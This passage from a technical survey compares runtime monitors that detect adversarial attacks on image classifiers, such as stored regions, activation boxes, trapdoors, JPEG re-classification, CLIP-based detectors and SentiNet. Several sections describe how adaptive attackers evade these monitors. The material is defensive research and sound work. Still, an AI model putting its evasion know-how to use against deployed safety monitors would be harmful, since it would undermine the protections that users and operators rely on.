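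In *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025) tested the speed of Clemont, which seems to be the closest existing tool to one that checks images against stored regions. Clemont stores past images with their labels and raises an alarm when a new image is close to an old one but gets a different label. The researchers compared several kinds of index with brute force, which checks the new image against every stored one. Brute force was the fastest on all their benchmark sets, though they attribute this to the small number of stored items.

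Their tests also show that dividing the work by pixel speeds up the check. Two pictures are close in the maximum-change norm only if they are close in every group of pixels, so separate processors can each check one group. With 10,000 pictures of about 150,500 values each, 16 parallel threads cut the time for a k-d tree from 38 seconds per picture to 0.6, although the tree still needed 65 gigabytes of memory. The same division works for boxes. Sixteen processors could each check 192 of the 3,072 values, and the monitor would flag the picture only if all 16 accepted the same box.

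### How much of an adversarial region a box can hold

Lookup is fast enough for a traffic-sign classifier, but coverage is a much bigger problem. Suppose a flat boundary cuts off one corner of the perturbation budget, as in the two-pixel example, and every picture in that corner is adversarial. Let *z*ⱼ be the distance from the corner along value *j*, scaled so that the boundary meets each edge at distance 1. The adversarial pictures are those whose distances add up to at most 1, and in *d* dimensions they fill a volume of 1/*d*!, where *d*! is 1 × 2 × … × *d*.

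The largest box in this region starts at the corner and has sides that add up to 1. Its volume is the product of the sides, which is greatest when every side is 1/*d*. The box therefore covers this share of the region:

$$\frac{(1/d)^d}{1/d!} = \frac{d!}{d^d}$$

| Dimensions | Largest share one box can cover | Fewest boxes that could cover half |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1 |
| 3 | 22% | 3 |
| 5 | 3.8% | 14 |
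| 10 | 0.04% | 1,378 |
| 3,072 | about 10⁻¹³³² | more than 10¹³³¹ |

Real adversarial regions have more complicated shapes, and a box may fit some of them better than it fits a cut-off corner, but the counts from PARADE are no more encouraging. Dimitrov and colleagues give no formula for the size of a region, but their illustrations colour each pixel by the number of values it can take, which implies that the size is the product of those numbers. By that count, the two-level budget for the largest network contains about 10²¹⁴⁷ images, and the median region, with 10⁵⁷³ images, covers one part in 10¹⁵⁷⁴ of it.

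Nobody knows how many pictures within the budget are adversarial, and most may well be harmless. Even if only one in a million were adversarial, the region would contain one part in 10¹⁵⁶⁸ of the adversarial ones. Polyhedra help, but not nearly enough, because even a box drawn around the median polyhedron for the same network holds fewer than 10⁶⁵⁴ pictures.

### Measuring the share of attacks caught

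These fractions do not measure how many real attacks the monitor would catch, because attackers don't choose adversarial pictures at random. If every attacker ran the same program on the same picture with the same random seed, a region containing a single picture would catch every attack. But a region could also cover half the adversarial volume and catch nothing, if the attack programs only produced pictures in the other half.

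Volume is also a poor guide to where attacks land because nearly all of the volume of a high-dimensional region is near its surface. In *Black-Box Multi-Robustness Testing for Neural Networks*, Downing and Bultan calculate that about 86% of the volume of a 784-dimensional ball of radius 4 is more than 3.99 from the centre. An image of a handwritten digit has 784 dimensions, one for each pixel. Zhang and colleagues designed PREMAP to match the volume of the true set, so its coverage figures need the same caution.

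A box can miss an attack that resembles the ones used to build it. Suppose a new attack has a 99.9% chance of satisfying each pair of limits, independently of the others. Its chance of satisfying all 3,072 pairs is 0.999³⁰⁷², or about 4.6%.

To measure the true share, engineers need attacks that played no part in building the regions. They count how many of the successful ones fall inside a stored region. The answer will depend heavily on how the new attacks differ from the old, so they should report it separately for:

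- the same source picture and attack program, with a new random start;
- the same source picture and a different attack program;
- a new photograph of the same sign;
- a sign that contributed no stored regions.

If none of 1,000 such attacks falls inside a region, the engineers can be 95% confident that the monitor catches less than 0.3% of attacks of that kind. Adding the test to PARADE would take little extra work, since PARADE already generates thousands of attacks for each region of pixel changes.

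### Why a new photograph falls outside

A stored region will almost certainly not contain an attack on a new photograph of the same sign. Dimitrov and colleagues define each region of pixel changes around one source picture, and every picture in the region must be within the budget of that source. An attack on a new photograph must be within the budget of the new photograph. If the budget is two levels per pixel value and the photographs differ by more than four levels in even one value, no picture can satisfy both conditions.

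Suppose one pixel value is 100 in the source picture and 105 in the new photograph. The stored region covers at most 98 to 102 for that value, and an attack on the new photograph can only change it to between 103 and 107. Any attacked version of the photograph must therefore fall outside the region, whatever its other 3,071 values are.

Two photographs taken from a moving car will almost always differ by this much somewhere. A slight change in daylight could brighten the whole picture by five levels, and moving a sign's red border by one pixel could change some values by 100 or more. Nobody appears to have measured this effect on stored regions, but given the size of these changes, a different result is unlikely.

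Adding source pictures doesn't solve the problem, because a new photograph would still differ from all of them. Storing regions for every picture in the German road-sign set, one for each of the 42 wrong labels, would mean computing about 2.2 million regions. That would take over eight years on one machine, and the regions would fill 13 gigabytes.

Lookup therefore suits attacks that reuse an adversarial image almost unchanged. Someone might upload a known adversarial picture to a website again, or pass it to others who make tiny edits before uploading it. A hash, which is a short fingerprint of a file, can catch exact copies with less computation. But changing one pixel changes the hash, while a box still matches after any change within its limits. On the road, a camera almost never takes the same picture twice, so lookup would miss nearly every attack. It would also miss attacks that exceed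 the budget, including most printed patches.

False alarms should be very rare. A clean picture would trigger one only if it matched a source picture to within the budget at every pixel and also got the wrong label. Withholding the label would then usually be the right decision.

The exception is a budget so large that the allowed changes to a "stop" picture overlap with those to a "speed limit 30" picture. Downing and Bultan treat the correct label as uncertain in such overlaps. In their tests with large Euclidean budgets, the overlaps contained between 1.8% and 3.6% of the apparent errors on three networks. Engineers could check for overlaps before storing a region.

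### Other uses of stored failures

Some researchers store summaries of past failures instead of exact pixel limits. These summaries might carry over better to new photographs. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) proposes condensing each picture into a "semantic heatmap". For each class, the monitor would store one summary heatmap of correctly classified pictures and another of adversarial pictures wrongly given that label. It would flag a new picture whose heatmap overlaps more with the adversarial heatmap than with the correct one. *AntidoteRT* (2022) stores patterns of activations that lead to wrong labels, but it is designed for networks that an attacker tampered with during training.

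*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) uses an approximate cover of the unsafe regions of a control system to help train a network that certifies the system's safety. Regions that are too large only waste some effort there, because the program checks each sampled point exactly before training on it. A monitor can't make this check because it doesn't know the true label of an incoming image, so if its regions are too large, it will flag images that the classifier gets right.

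### Storing safe regions instead

The opposite policy is to store regions where the classifier is proven to be right and flag everything else. Păsăreanu and colleagues propose, but did not build, run-time guards for autonomous vehicles that trigger a fail-safe action when an input falls outside the proven regions. Such a monitor would miss no attack as long as the proofs held and the stored labels were right, but it would also flag every clean image outside the regions.

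*DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) finds candidate regions by grouping similar training inputs, dividing the groups until each contains only one label. It then draws a ball around the centre of each group, with a radius equal to the members' average distance from the centre. A verifier checks whether the classifier mislabels any input in the ball.

Verifying regions worked fairly well for the aircraft network, which has five inputs. The verifier had up to 12 hours for each of the 40 densest groups and proved 18 of them safe. Păsăreanu and colleagues later reported 177 proven regions for the aircraft system, 125 of them safe against every wrong label and 52 only against particular ones.

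Gopinath and colleagues tested the ten densest groups of handwritten digits and found adversarial examples in all of them. In eight groups, they found one for every wrong label they checked, and in the other two, for every wrong label except the least likely. Of the 7,553 groups, 3,029 contained only one picture, so they had no average distance from which to set a radius. Even a successful proof of robustness depends on the training labels, because the network can give the group's label to pictures in the ball for which that label is wrong.

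The program in *LEVIS* (Chehade, Li and colleagues, 2024) calculates each ball's radius instead of guessing it. It starts at a correctly classified picture, searches for the nearest adversarial example and uses the distance to it as the radius. It then moves to new centres to build a collection of balls. On networks with 894 neurons, one search took 1.34 seconds on average for digits and 5.96 seconds for colour photographs. Most of the balls for digits had a radius below 0.07 in the maximum-change norm, or about 18 grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

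Every pixel of a new picture would have to be within those 18 levels of the same pixel in a stored centre, and shifting a digit sideways by one pixel is enough to exceed that limit. For road signs, the monitor would probably flag almost every clean picture, so the car would slow down at nearly every sign. The policy is more plausible for the aircraft network because its five inputs leave far less space to cover.

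## Comparing internal activations with stored patterns

A new photograph of a stop sign usually falls outside every stored pixel region, but its activations in the network's late layers can still resemble those of earlier photographs. Training pushes these layers to respond similarly to all pictures of a class. A monitor that stores ranges of activations can therefore cover many photographs with one pattern.

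The monitor loses the proof in exchange. A region of activations can still determine the classifier's label, because the remaining layers compute the label from those activations. But unlike a pixel region, it has no source picture to establish what the pictures in it really show. A genuine speed-limit sign and an attacked stop sign could produce identical activations, and a monitor that uses only activations could not tell them apart.

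### Boxes around normal activations

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, describe a simple monitor of this kind. Engineers build it after training the classifier:

1. They run the training pictures through the classifier and keep the ones it labels correctly.
2. For each class, they record the activations in a layer near the output. A layer of 84 neurons gives 84 numbers per picture.
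3. They group similar sets of activations into clusters.
4. For each cluster, they store the lowest and highest value of every neuron, which together form a box.

Clustering matters because a class can contain distinct groups, such as signs photographed by day and by night. A single box around both groups would also include the empty space between them, where an attack could go unnoticed.

The monitor reads the activations as the classifier processes an image. It then compares them with the boxes for the label that the classifier returned, and flags the image if the activations are outside all of them. If the monitor covers several layers, it accepts an image only when the activations at every layer fall inside at least one box.

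A box for 84 neurons has 168 limits, compared with 6,144 for a pixel box in the traffic-sign example. On a laptop, the monitor took 9.2 seconds to check the 12,630 test pictures of German road signs, or about 0.7 milliseconds each. The road-sign set had too few training pictures per class to fill out the boxes, so Henzinger and colleagues used coarser clusters and enlarged each box by 10%. With larger boxes, the monitor raises fewer false alarms but misses more of the pictures it should flag.

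The monitor never flags a picture that engineers used to build its boxes, but it is not guaranteed to flag an attack. Henzinger and colleagues note that a picture whose activations fall inside a box may still belong to another class. They designed the monitor to detect pictures from classes missing from the training data. Attacks are harder to detect, because an attacker who raises the score for "speed limit 30" may also push the activations in the late layers towards those of real speed-limit signs.

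Ferreira and colleagues tested a box monitor on FGSM, a quick attack that changes every pixel value by the same amount in whichever direction increases the classifier's error. On road signs, the monitor flagged essentially all the attacked pictures and all the clean ones. On colour photographs, it flagged 84% of the attacked pictures and 92% of the clean ones, worse than guessing. In a separate timing test, the monitor took 53 milliseconds per picture, longer than the 33 available per frame. However, the classifier was small, and the researchers compressed the activations to two dimensions before drawing the boxes, which may have discarded much of the useful information.

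In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022), box monitors did better on larger networks. On average across 54 combinations of dataset, network and type of unusual input, the monitor caught 77% of the classifier's errors, and 68% of its alarms were for real errors. Only a third of the combinations involved attacks. The rest used unfamiliar classes or changes such as blur, so the averages do not show how well the monitor detects attacks alone.

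Guérin and colleagues also show why the boxes should exclude misclassified training pictures. One of their networks mislabelled only 127 of 50,000 training pictures, but such pictures often have activations far from the rest of their class, so including them enlarges the box. Leaving them out raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in the share of alarms that were correct.

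*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) describes a monitor that can't raise a false alarm over a small disturbance to a training picture, such as camera noise. For each training picture, a program calculates the range of activations that any change up to a set size could produce, then widens the monitor's box of accepted activations to include the whole range. This can also help an attacker, because a monitor that uses one box for all classes must accept every adversarial example within that distance of a training picture.

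### Adding boxes for known errors

*Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) describes a monitor that stores two sets of boxes for each label. "Correct" boxes contain the activations of images that were correctly given the label, and "error" boxes contain those of images that were wrongly given it. The monitor accepts a new image if its activations fall only in a correct box, reports "uncertain" if they fall in both kinds, and rejects the image otherwise.

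Suppose the monitor watches two neurons, and the classifier has labelled eight known pictures "speed limit 30". Four are speed-limit signs, with activations (0.2, 0.6), (0.3, 0.7), (0.5, 0.9) and (0.6, 0.8). The other four are stop signs, with activations (0.5, 0.3), (0.6, 0.4), (0.7, 0.7) and (0.8, 0.6).

Without clustering, the correct box runs from 0.2 to 0.6 for the first neuron and from 0.6 to 0.9 for the second. The error box runs from 0.5 to 0.8 for the first and from 0.3 to 0.7 for the second. The boxes overlap where the first neuron is between 0.5 and 0.6 and the second is between 0.6 and 0.7, even though none of the eight pictures falls in that region.

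Splitting each group into two clusters, in the order listed, gives four small boxes with no overlap. The answers for five new pictures with the same label change as follows:

| Activations of new picture | One box per group | Two boxes per group |
|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 0.65) | Accept | Accept |
| (0.40, 0.75) | Accept | Reject |
| (0.55, 0.65) | Uncertain | Reject |
| (0.75, 0.65) | Reject | Reject |
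| (0.90, 0.90) | Reject | Reject |

Clustering removes the uncertain answer, but the monitor now also rejects (0.40, 0.75), a point between the two clusters that could easily come from an ordinary speed-limit sign. If the clusters were small enough, each box would contain a single picture and the monitor would reject nearly every new one.

The error boxes can only change "accept" to "uncertain", because the monitor already rejects anything outside the correct boxes. They are still useful for diagnosis. If their overlap with the correct boxes disappears with smaller clusters, the original boxes were too coarse. If it remains, the network may be mixing up the two groups, which better boxes won't fix.

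Wu and colleagues built their error boxes from ordinary mistakes and tested the monitor on unfamiliar pictures, such as clothing shown to a digit classifier, but not on attacks. An engineer could build the error boxes from adversarial examples instead. This would also provide far more data, since an accurate classifier makes few ordinary mistakes but attack software can produce thousands of adversarial examples.

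### Comparing heatmaps of clean and attacked pictures

The heatmap method in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* stores patterns from attacked pictures. It describes each picture with 18 concepts, such as "wheels", "ears" and "metallic". A linear formula converts 512 of the classifier's activations into the format of CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a phrase. The monitor then compares the concepts in pairs, checking, for example, whether the picture matches "wheels" better than "ears". The results form the picture's heatmap, an 18 by 18 grid of ones and zeros.

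Each class has one summary heatmap for clean pictures and one for pictures that attacks made the classifier assign to that class. A cell in a summary is 1 if the comparison holds for at least 60% of the pictures in that group.

When the classifier labels a new picture "truck", the monitor flags it if it overlaps more with the adversarial "truck" summary than with the clean one:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{cells that are 1 in both heatmaps}}{\text{cells that are 1 in at least one}}$$

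The comparison can work because an attacked picture of a cat may match the stored pattern for "wheels" well enough to be classified as a truck, but its matches with patterns unrelated to trucks still differ from those of a real truck picture.

The researchers tested the method on photographs in ten classes and limited changes to at most 8 brightness levels. They built the summaries from three quarters of the test pictures and evaluated the monitor on the rest. The PGD attack takes many small steps, and the FAB attack searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier.

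| Attack | Attacked pictures flagged | Clean pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 74.0% | 5.7% |
| FAB | 68.3% | 5.0% |
| PGD | 67.8% | 20.8% |
| Random mixture | 63.1% | 15.3% |

The results vary widely between classes. Under PGD, the monitor flagged 95% of attacked pictures labelled "cat", but also 55% of the clean ones. For "truck", it flagged 52% of attacked pictures and 10% of clean ones. The summaries came from the same kinds of attack as the test pictures, so these rates may not hold for new kinds of attack.

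The monitor also flagged 9.7% of images altered by a Euclidean version of PGD. This low rate is weak evidence that the monitor misses successful attacks, because the classifier still labelled 96.3% of those images correctly.

The method needs little computation at run time. It doesn't have to run CLIP itself, only apply a linear formula with about 262,000 weights and make the comparisons between concepts.

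### Checking how activations follow from one another

*NIC* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2019) models normal activations in more detail than boxes do, using only clean pictures. NIC stands for "neural-network invariant checking", where an invariant is a pattern that normally holds. Some of its models describe the usual activations within each layer, and others describe which neurons usually become active after a given set was active in the previous layer. NIC can therefore flag a picture whose activations look normal in every layer but do not normally occur together. It combines the results of all these models into one decision.

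Ma and colleagues tested NIC with 11 kinds of attack on 13 networks, including attacks that add patches or spots of dirt. It detected more than 90% of the attacks, with a false positive rate below 4% in most cases and below 15% on ImageNet. They also designed an adaptive attack with full knowledge of NIC. To evade NIC on handwritten digits, adversarial examples needed changes 1.4 times as large on average and took 1,200 times as long to construct. This makes attacks considerably harder, but an attacker who prepares pictures in advance may have enough time.

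NIC also needs a lot of computation. According to *Can the state of relevant neurons in a deep neural networks serve* (2020), it uses all 3,172 neurons of a classifier for small photographs and runs many models in parallel. The same paper proposes watching only the most relevant neurons, though this method's false positive rate reached about 14% in a test with a strong Euclidean attack.

### Planting weaknesses that attract attacks

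The monitors above leave the classifier unchanged. In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) instead train the classifier with deliberate weaknesses, called trapdoors, so that attacks produce activations the monitor can recognise.

To protect the label "speed limit 30", engineers add a faint pattern to randomly chosen training pictures of other signs and change their labels to "speed limit 30". In the single-label version, the pattern is a 6-by-6-pixel square in the bottom right corner. Each new pixel value is 90% of the original plus 10% of the pattern, so an original value of 100 and a pattern value of 200 give 110. Training on these pictures alongside the normal ones teaches the classifier to return "speed limit 30" whenever the pattern is present.

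Attack programs typically search for the change that most easily produces the wrong label. The trapdoor provides an easy one, so the search tends to produce pictures whose activations resemble those of pictures with the pattern. Engineers record the average activations of such pictures as the trapdoor's signature *s*. The monitor compares a new picture's activations *a* with the signature for the returned label:

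$$\cos(a,s) = \frac{a \cdot s}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert s\rVert}$$

This score is the cosine of the angle between the two sets of activations. It doesn't depend on their overall size, and it is 1 when they point in the same direction. For example, with two neurons and a signature of (3, 4), a picture with activations of (6, 7) scores 0.998 and one with activations of (5, 0) scores 0.6. With a threshold of 0.9, the monitor would flag only the first picture.

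Shan and colleagues proved that pictures with activations close enough to the trapdoor's will very probably receive the target label. They did not prove that every attack leads there, so they tested six attack methods against each of four classifiers. The attackers had the classifier but did not know about the trapdoors. At a 5% false positive rate, the true positive rates were:

| Pictures | One label protected | All labels protected |
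|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.0–100% | 94.1–100% |
| German road signs | 93.8–100% | 95.6–98.3% |
| Colour photographs | 96.4–100% | 94.0–100% |
| Faces | 96.8–100% | 94.8–100% |

Each range runs from the hardest to the easiest attack to detect. Protecting all labels reduced accuracy on normal pictures by at most 1.04% and lengthened training by up to half. A 5% false positive rate would mean about 90 false alarms a minute in the traffic-sign example. With all labels protected and a 2% false positive rate, the monitor still detected at least 88.3% of attacks.

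The trapdoors also made it harder to attack the protected classifier with adversarial examples built on another network. No more than 3% of the examples built on the original classifier, which had no trapdoors, fooled the version with trapdoors. When attackers instead trained a substitute by querying the protected road-sign classifier, the substitute inherited the trapdoors, and the monitor detected over 95% of the resulting attacks.

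These results do not hold against an attacker who adapts to the defence. Carlini (2020) reduced the basic version's true positive rate to 0% within the original perturbation limits in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*. Shan and colleagues responded by randomising the signatures and using multiple trapdoors, but describe their results with these changes as preliminary.

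### Training a second network against adaptive attackers

In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) include adaptive attacks in the detector's training. The detector is a second network that checks the labels from the classifier, which they leave unchanged. They call it a verifier, although it doesn't produce proofs.

The second network starts as a copy of the classifier. During its training, a program repeatedly alters pictures to make the classifier give a chosen wrong label, reduce the second network's confidence in the right label, and make the activations resemble those of clean pictures from the chosen class. To match the activations, the program uses a signature for each class, based on up to 256 activations that best separate genuine members of the class from attacked pictures. The second network then learns to give the altered pictures their original labels.

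The signatures are no longer needed after training. At run time, both networks process the picture, and the monitor calculates

$$A(x) = 1 - p(x)$$

where *p*(*x*) is the probability that the second network gives to the classifier's label. If the classifier returns "speed limit 30" and the second network gives that label a probability of 0.08, the score is 0.92. Each label has its own threshold, which Vashagh and Razavi-Far set so that about 5% of clean pictures exceed it.

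They tested the method on two sets of colour photographs, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, and on SVHN, a set of house-number pictures. Without an attack, the monitor flagged between 5.1% and 5.6% of clean pictures and took at most 1.4 milliseconds per picture on average. They give no detection rates for attackers who ignore the second network. Their adaptive attackers tried to fool both networks at once, and the true positive rates at a 5% false positive rate were much lower than those for trapdoors against unaware attackers:

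| Dataset | Second network, maximum-change attack (PGD) | Second network, Euclidean attack | Best of four simpler detectors, maximum-change attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 38.8% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| SVHN | 41.7% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| STL-10 | 46.9% | 62.0% | 0.2% |

Two of the simpler detectors used activations. One, a trained formula that separates clean from attacked activations, caught no attacks on any dataset. The other, which measures how far activations are from normal ones, caught at most 1.4%. Box monitors would probably do badly too, because an attacker who knows the boxes can search for a picture that gets the wrong label but whose activations stay inside a box.

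The poor Euclidean results on CIFAR-10 and SVHN may be due to the size of the attack's budget. The second network was trained on changes of up to 8 levels per value. For a 32 by 32 colour picture on the 0-to-1 scale, these changes have a Euclidean length of at most 1.74. The Euclidean attack had a budget of 3.0, so it could make much larger changes than those used in training. STL-10 pictures are larger, so their training changes could exceed 3.0.

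Vashagh and Razavi-Far also tested the method with parts removed. Without adaptive training, 99.8% of attacks in a CIFAR-10 test got past the monitor, compared with 53.8% for the full method. Removing the activation signatures lowered the share of PGD attacks that got through in the main CIFAR-10 tests from 57% to 51%, but the second network became less accurate on clean pictures.

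## Detectors that examine the image or the sequence of queries

A monitor can detect attacks without keeping a record of activations. It can alter the image slightly and classify it again, run a second model on it, look for a small area that controls the label, or compare the image with those users sent earlier. None of these methods needs stored adversarial regions, and most leave the classifier unchanged. They differ mainly in which attackers they fail to detect.

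### Classifying an altered copy

Many adversarial examples lie just past the boundary between two labels, so a small unrelated change to the image can push them back across it. An unaltered image, such as a photo of a stop sign, usually keeps its label after the same change.

The monitor in *VisionGuard* (Kantaros, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020) uses JPEG compression as the unrelated change:

1. The classifier processes the picture *x* and gives each class a probability. Call this list *g*(*x*).
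2. The monitor compresses the picture at JPEG quality 92 out of 100, which discards a little fine detail.
3. The classifier processes the compressed picture *x*′ and gives a second list, *g*(*x*′).
4. The monitor flags the picture if the two lists differ by at least a set threshold.

The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(p,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The monitor uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence to compare the classifier's probabilities for an image before and after compression. The divergence is zero when the two lists of probabilities are identical. Its value depends on which list comes first, so the monitor calculates it both ways and uses the smaller result as the score. With two classes, if compression moves a clean image's probabilities from (0.90, 0.10) to (0.88, 0.12), the score is 0.002. If compression moves an attacked image's probabilities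 from (0.30, 0.70) to (0.80, 0.20), the score is 0.53.

Kantaros and colleagues report AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen attacked picture scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. They tested FGSM, PGD, JSMA (which changes a few values at a time) and the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW), which searches for a very small change that still fools the classifier. JSMA ran out of memory on the largest pictures.

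| Pictures | AUC, worst to best attack | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 57.1–96.3% | 1.6 ms |
| Colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels | 76.9–94.2% | 18.7 ms |
| ImageNet photographs, 224 by 224 pixels | 85.6–99.8% | 80 ms |

An AUC leaves open how many attacks the monitor would catch at a tolerable false positive rate. A rough conversion is possible if the clean and attacked scores follow two bell curves of equal width. At a 5% false positive rate,

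$$\text{true positive rate} = \Phi\left(\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC}) - 1.645\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 99% then corresponds to catching 95% of attacks, but 90% corresponds to only 57%, and 80% to 32%. By this estimate, the monitor would catch between 27% and 72% of attacks on the small photographs. Even that is approximate, because Kantaros and colleagues also counted failed attacks and misclassified clean pictures as things to detect.

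Random noise barely affects the score. When Kantaros and colleagues added noise to clean images without changing their correct labels, the score did not distinguish the noisy images from the originals (AUC 45–55%). This is desirable because a dusty camera lens should not trigger alarms.

The method depends on the attacked image staying close to a boundary, so an attacker who can push it further from the boundary can be harder to catch. On the small photographs, the AUC for FGSM fell from 84.1% to 76.9% as the allowed change grew from 0.01 to 0.2 on a scale of 0 to 1. But on ImageNet the AUC rose, so a larger change does not always help the attacker.

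An attacker who knows about the compression can also search for a picture whose label stays the same after compression. To counter this, Kantaros and colleagues suggest choosing the compression setting at random for each picture. In a preliminary test, the AUC fell by only 2–5% when the attacker had the wrong value for the difference between the two lists. But an attacker could optimise one picture against many settings at once, which the test did not cover. Kantaros and colleagues left physical attacks to future work.

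### Running a second model on the picture

VisionGuard uses the same classifier twice, so its scores depend on that classifier. A separate model can avoid this dependence by examining only the image. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a phrase. Its monitor uses ten phrases, including "An image with corrupted pixels" and "An image with high-frequency noise".

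To set it up, engineers need about 200 clean pictures of the kind the system will see. They measure how well each picture matches each phrase, then rescale the results so that every phrase has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, finds the weighted combination *v* of the ten phrases that varies most among the clean pictures. For a new picture with rescaled matches *u*, the score is

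$$s = u \cdot v$$

Suppose there are two phrases, and clean pictures have average matches of 0.20 and 0.21 with them, with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.01. A new picture with matches of 0.24 and 0.23 is two standard deviations above average on both. If the weights are 0.71 and 0.71, its score is 2.8, while the average clean picture scores 0.

It's not obvious why the direction in which clean pictures vary most should be the one that reveals attacks. The choice rests on an experiment in which this combination had an average AUC of 92.5%, slightly better than the 91.0% of a plain average. The phrases matter more, since "a noisy image" was nearly useless even though it means almost the same as phrases that worked.

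The detector never trains on attacked pictures, but Krakover and colleagues chose the phrases and the formula based on how well they worked on a validation set that included attacks. For one of the four classifiers, the main results are identical to the validation results, so they may be slightly optimistic. The table covers photographs in 200 classes. Attacks with a fixed limit on the size of their changes could alter each value in an image by up to 8 brightness levels.

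| Attack | AUC, worst to best of four classifiers |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 93.8–99.6% |
| PGD | 95.4–99.7% |
| BIM (similar to PGD) | 83.2–99.4% |
| AutoAttack (a combination of strong attacks) | 96.8–99.8% |
| Square Attack (black-box) | 93.6–98.2% |
| DeepFool | 63.5–85.6% |
| CW | 62.8–86.3% |

DeepFool and CW both search for very small changes to the image. Krakover and colleagues found that these changes tend to follow the edges of objects, whereas those from the other attacks look more like noise, which is what the phrases describe. By the bell-curve estimate, the monitor would catch 12% to 46% of CW attacks at a 5% false positive rate.

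The time averaged 9.1 milliseconds per picture on a desktop graphics card, in batches of 64. A car receives one frame at a time and would need over two seconds to collect 64, so a single picture may take longer than 9.1 milliseconds. One pass through a CLIP-style model can still fit within the 33 milliseconds available per frame.

The detector uses no information from the classifier, so an operator can keep using it after changing the classifier, subject to new tests. However, it doesn't show whether an attack worked, and it may flag grainy night-time pictures that the classifier labels correctly, since grain is a kind of noise. An attacker who knows about the monitor could download CLIP and attack both models together. Krakover and colleagues did not test this case.

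A detector can work without a large model. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calculates 51 statistics from the image, mostly about fine detail and the directions of edges, and passes them to a small trained classifier. In tests on a mixture of clean and attacked images, using kinds of attack that were not in its training data, its accuracy ranged from 86.2% to 99.6%. The best version averaged 95.2%. If that version misclassified clean and attacked images at the same rate, its false positive rate would be about 5%.

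### Profiling a vision-language classifier

Some systems classify images with a CLIP-style model, which compares the image with phrases such as "a photo of a truck" and returns the class whose phrase matches best. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) presents a detector for such systems. An attack only has to change how well the image matches the class phrases, but it may also change the matches with unrelated phrases in ways not seen in clean images.

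The detector measures how well the image matches 70 general phrases about animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. It condenses these matches into 43 numbers. Some summarize each category, for example by its average and strongest match. Others measure whether phrases with similar meanings get similar matches, and how far the strongest categories are from their usual pattern in clean images. The detector also slightly shifts, blurs or changes the contrast of the image and measures how much the matches change. A small network, trained on clean and attacked images, turns the 43 numbers into a score.

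The tests covered three datasets of photographs and three versions of the model. In one column below, the detector was trained on the same attack it was tested on, and in another it was trained only on PGD. The last column gives results for attackers who optimised their images against the detector as well as the model, and covers two of the datasets and one version of the model.

| Attack | AUC, trained on this attack | AUC, trained on PGD only | AUC, attacker knows the detector |
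|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 94.7–99.0% | – | 82.4–86.0% |
| MI-FGSM (PGD with momentum) | 94.7–99.95% | 92.4–99.5% | Not tested |
| CW | 91.7–99.95% | 90.4–98.7% | 78.6–81.4% |
| Flow (bends the picture slightly) | 99.2–99.9% | 90.1–96.6% | 76.9–84.1% |
| AutoAttack | 91.0–99.9% | 92.2–99.8% | Not tested |

The results for unfamiliar attacks are encouraging, especially for Flow, which moves pixels instead of changing their values as PGD does. An attacker gains far more from knowing the detector than from using an unfamiliar method.

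Vashagh and Razavi-Far also report that, for PGD attacks on small photographs, the full detector caught 92.9% at a 5% false positive rate, with an AUC of 98.7%. A version with only the category statistics caught 74.1% at the same false positive rate, with an AUC of 94.7%. The bell-curve estimate gives nearly the same true positive rates, 93% and 74%. If the estimate also holds for attackers who know the detector, the true positive rate against them would be only 27–45%.

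Much of the benefit comes from altering the picture, as VisionGuard does. Adding the shift, blur and contrast measurements to the category statistics raised the true positive rate from 74.1% to 88.3%, more than any other single addition. These measurements also take up most of the detector's running time. On a data-centre graphics card, the detector took 29 to 30 milliseconds per picture with the original and three altered copies, compared with 13 milliseconds without the copies. The longer time includes the classifier's main computation but leaves only about 3 milliseconds per frame for everything else.

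A much simpler detector, which uses only the classifier's highest class probability, sometimes did as well as the full profile. On one dataset with one version of the model, its AUC was at least 99.4% for every attack, and it beat the profile on four of the five. On another dataset, its AUC fell as low as 58%. The profile's main advantage is more consistent performance.

### Finding a small area that controls the label

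A patch attack depends entirely on the area the patch covers, so a monitor can check whether a small part of the image has too much influence on the label.

The monitor in *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) cuts out the suspicious area and tries it on other pictures:

1. It calculates a heatmap of how much each part of the picture contributed to the label, and keeps the parts above 15% of the maximum.
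2. It also tries removing the parts that support other likely labels, which helps to separate a patch from the real objects around it.
3. It pastes what remains onto 100 clean pictures and counts how many of them now get the suspicious label.
4. It pastes random noise of the same shape onto the same pictures and records the classifier's average confidence.

Step 4 is included because any large object can change a label by covering what is underneath. Noise of the same size would also cover it and lower the classifier's confidence. An adversarial patch changes many labels, while noise of the same size barely lowers confidence. The monitor flags images that show this combination much more strongly than clean images do.

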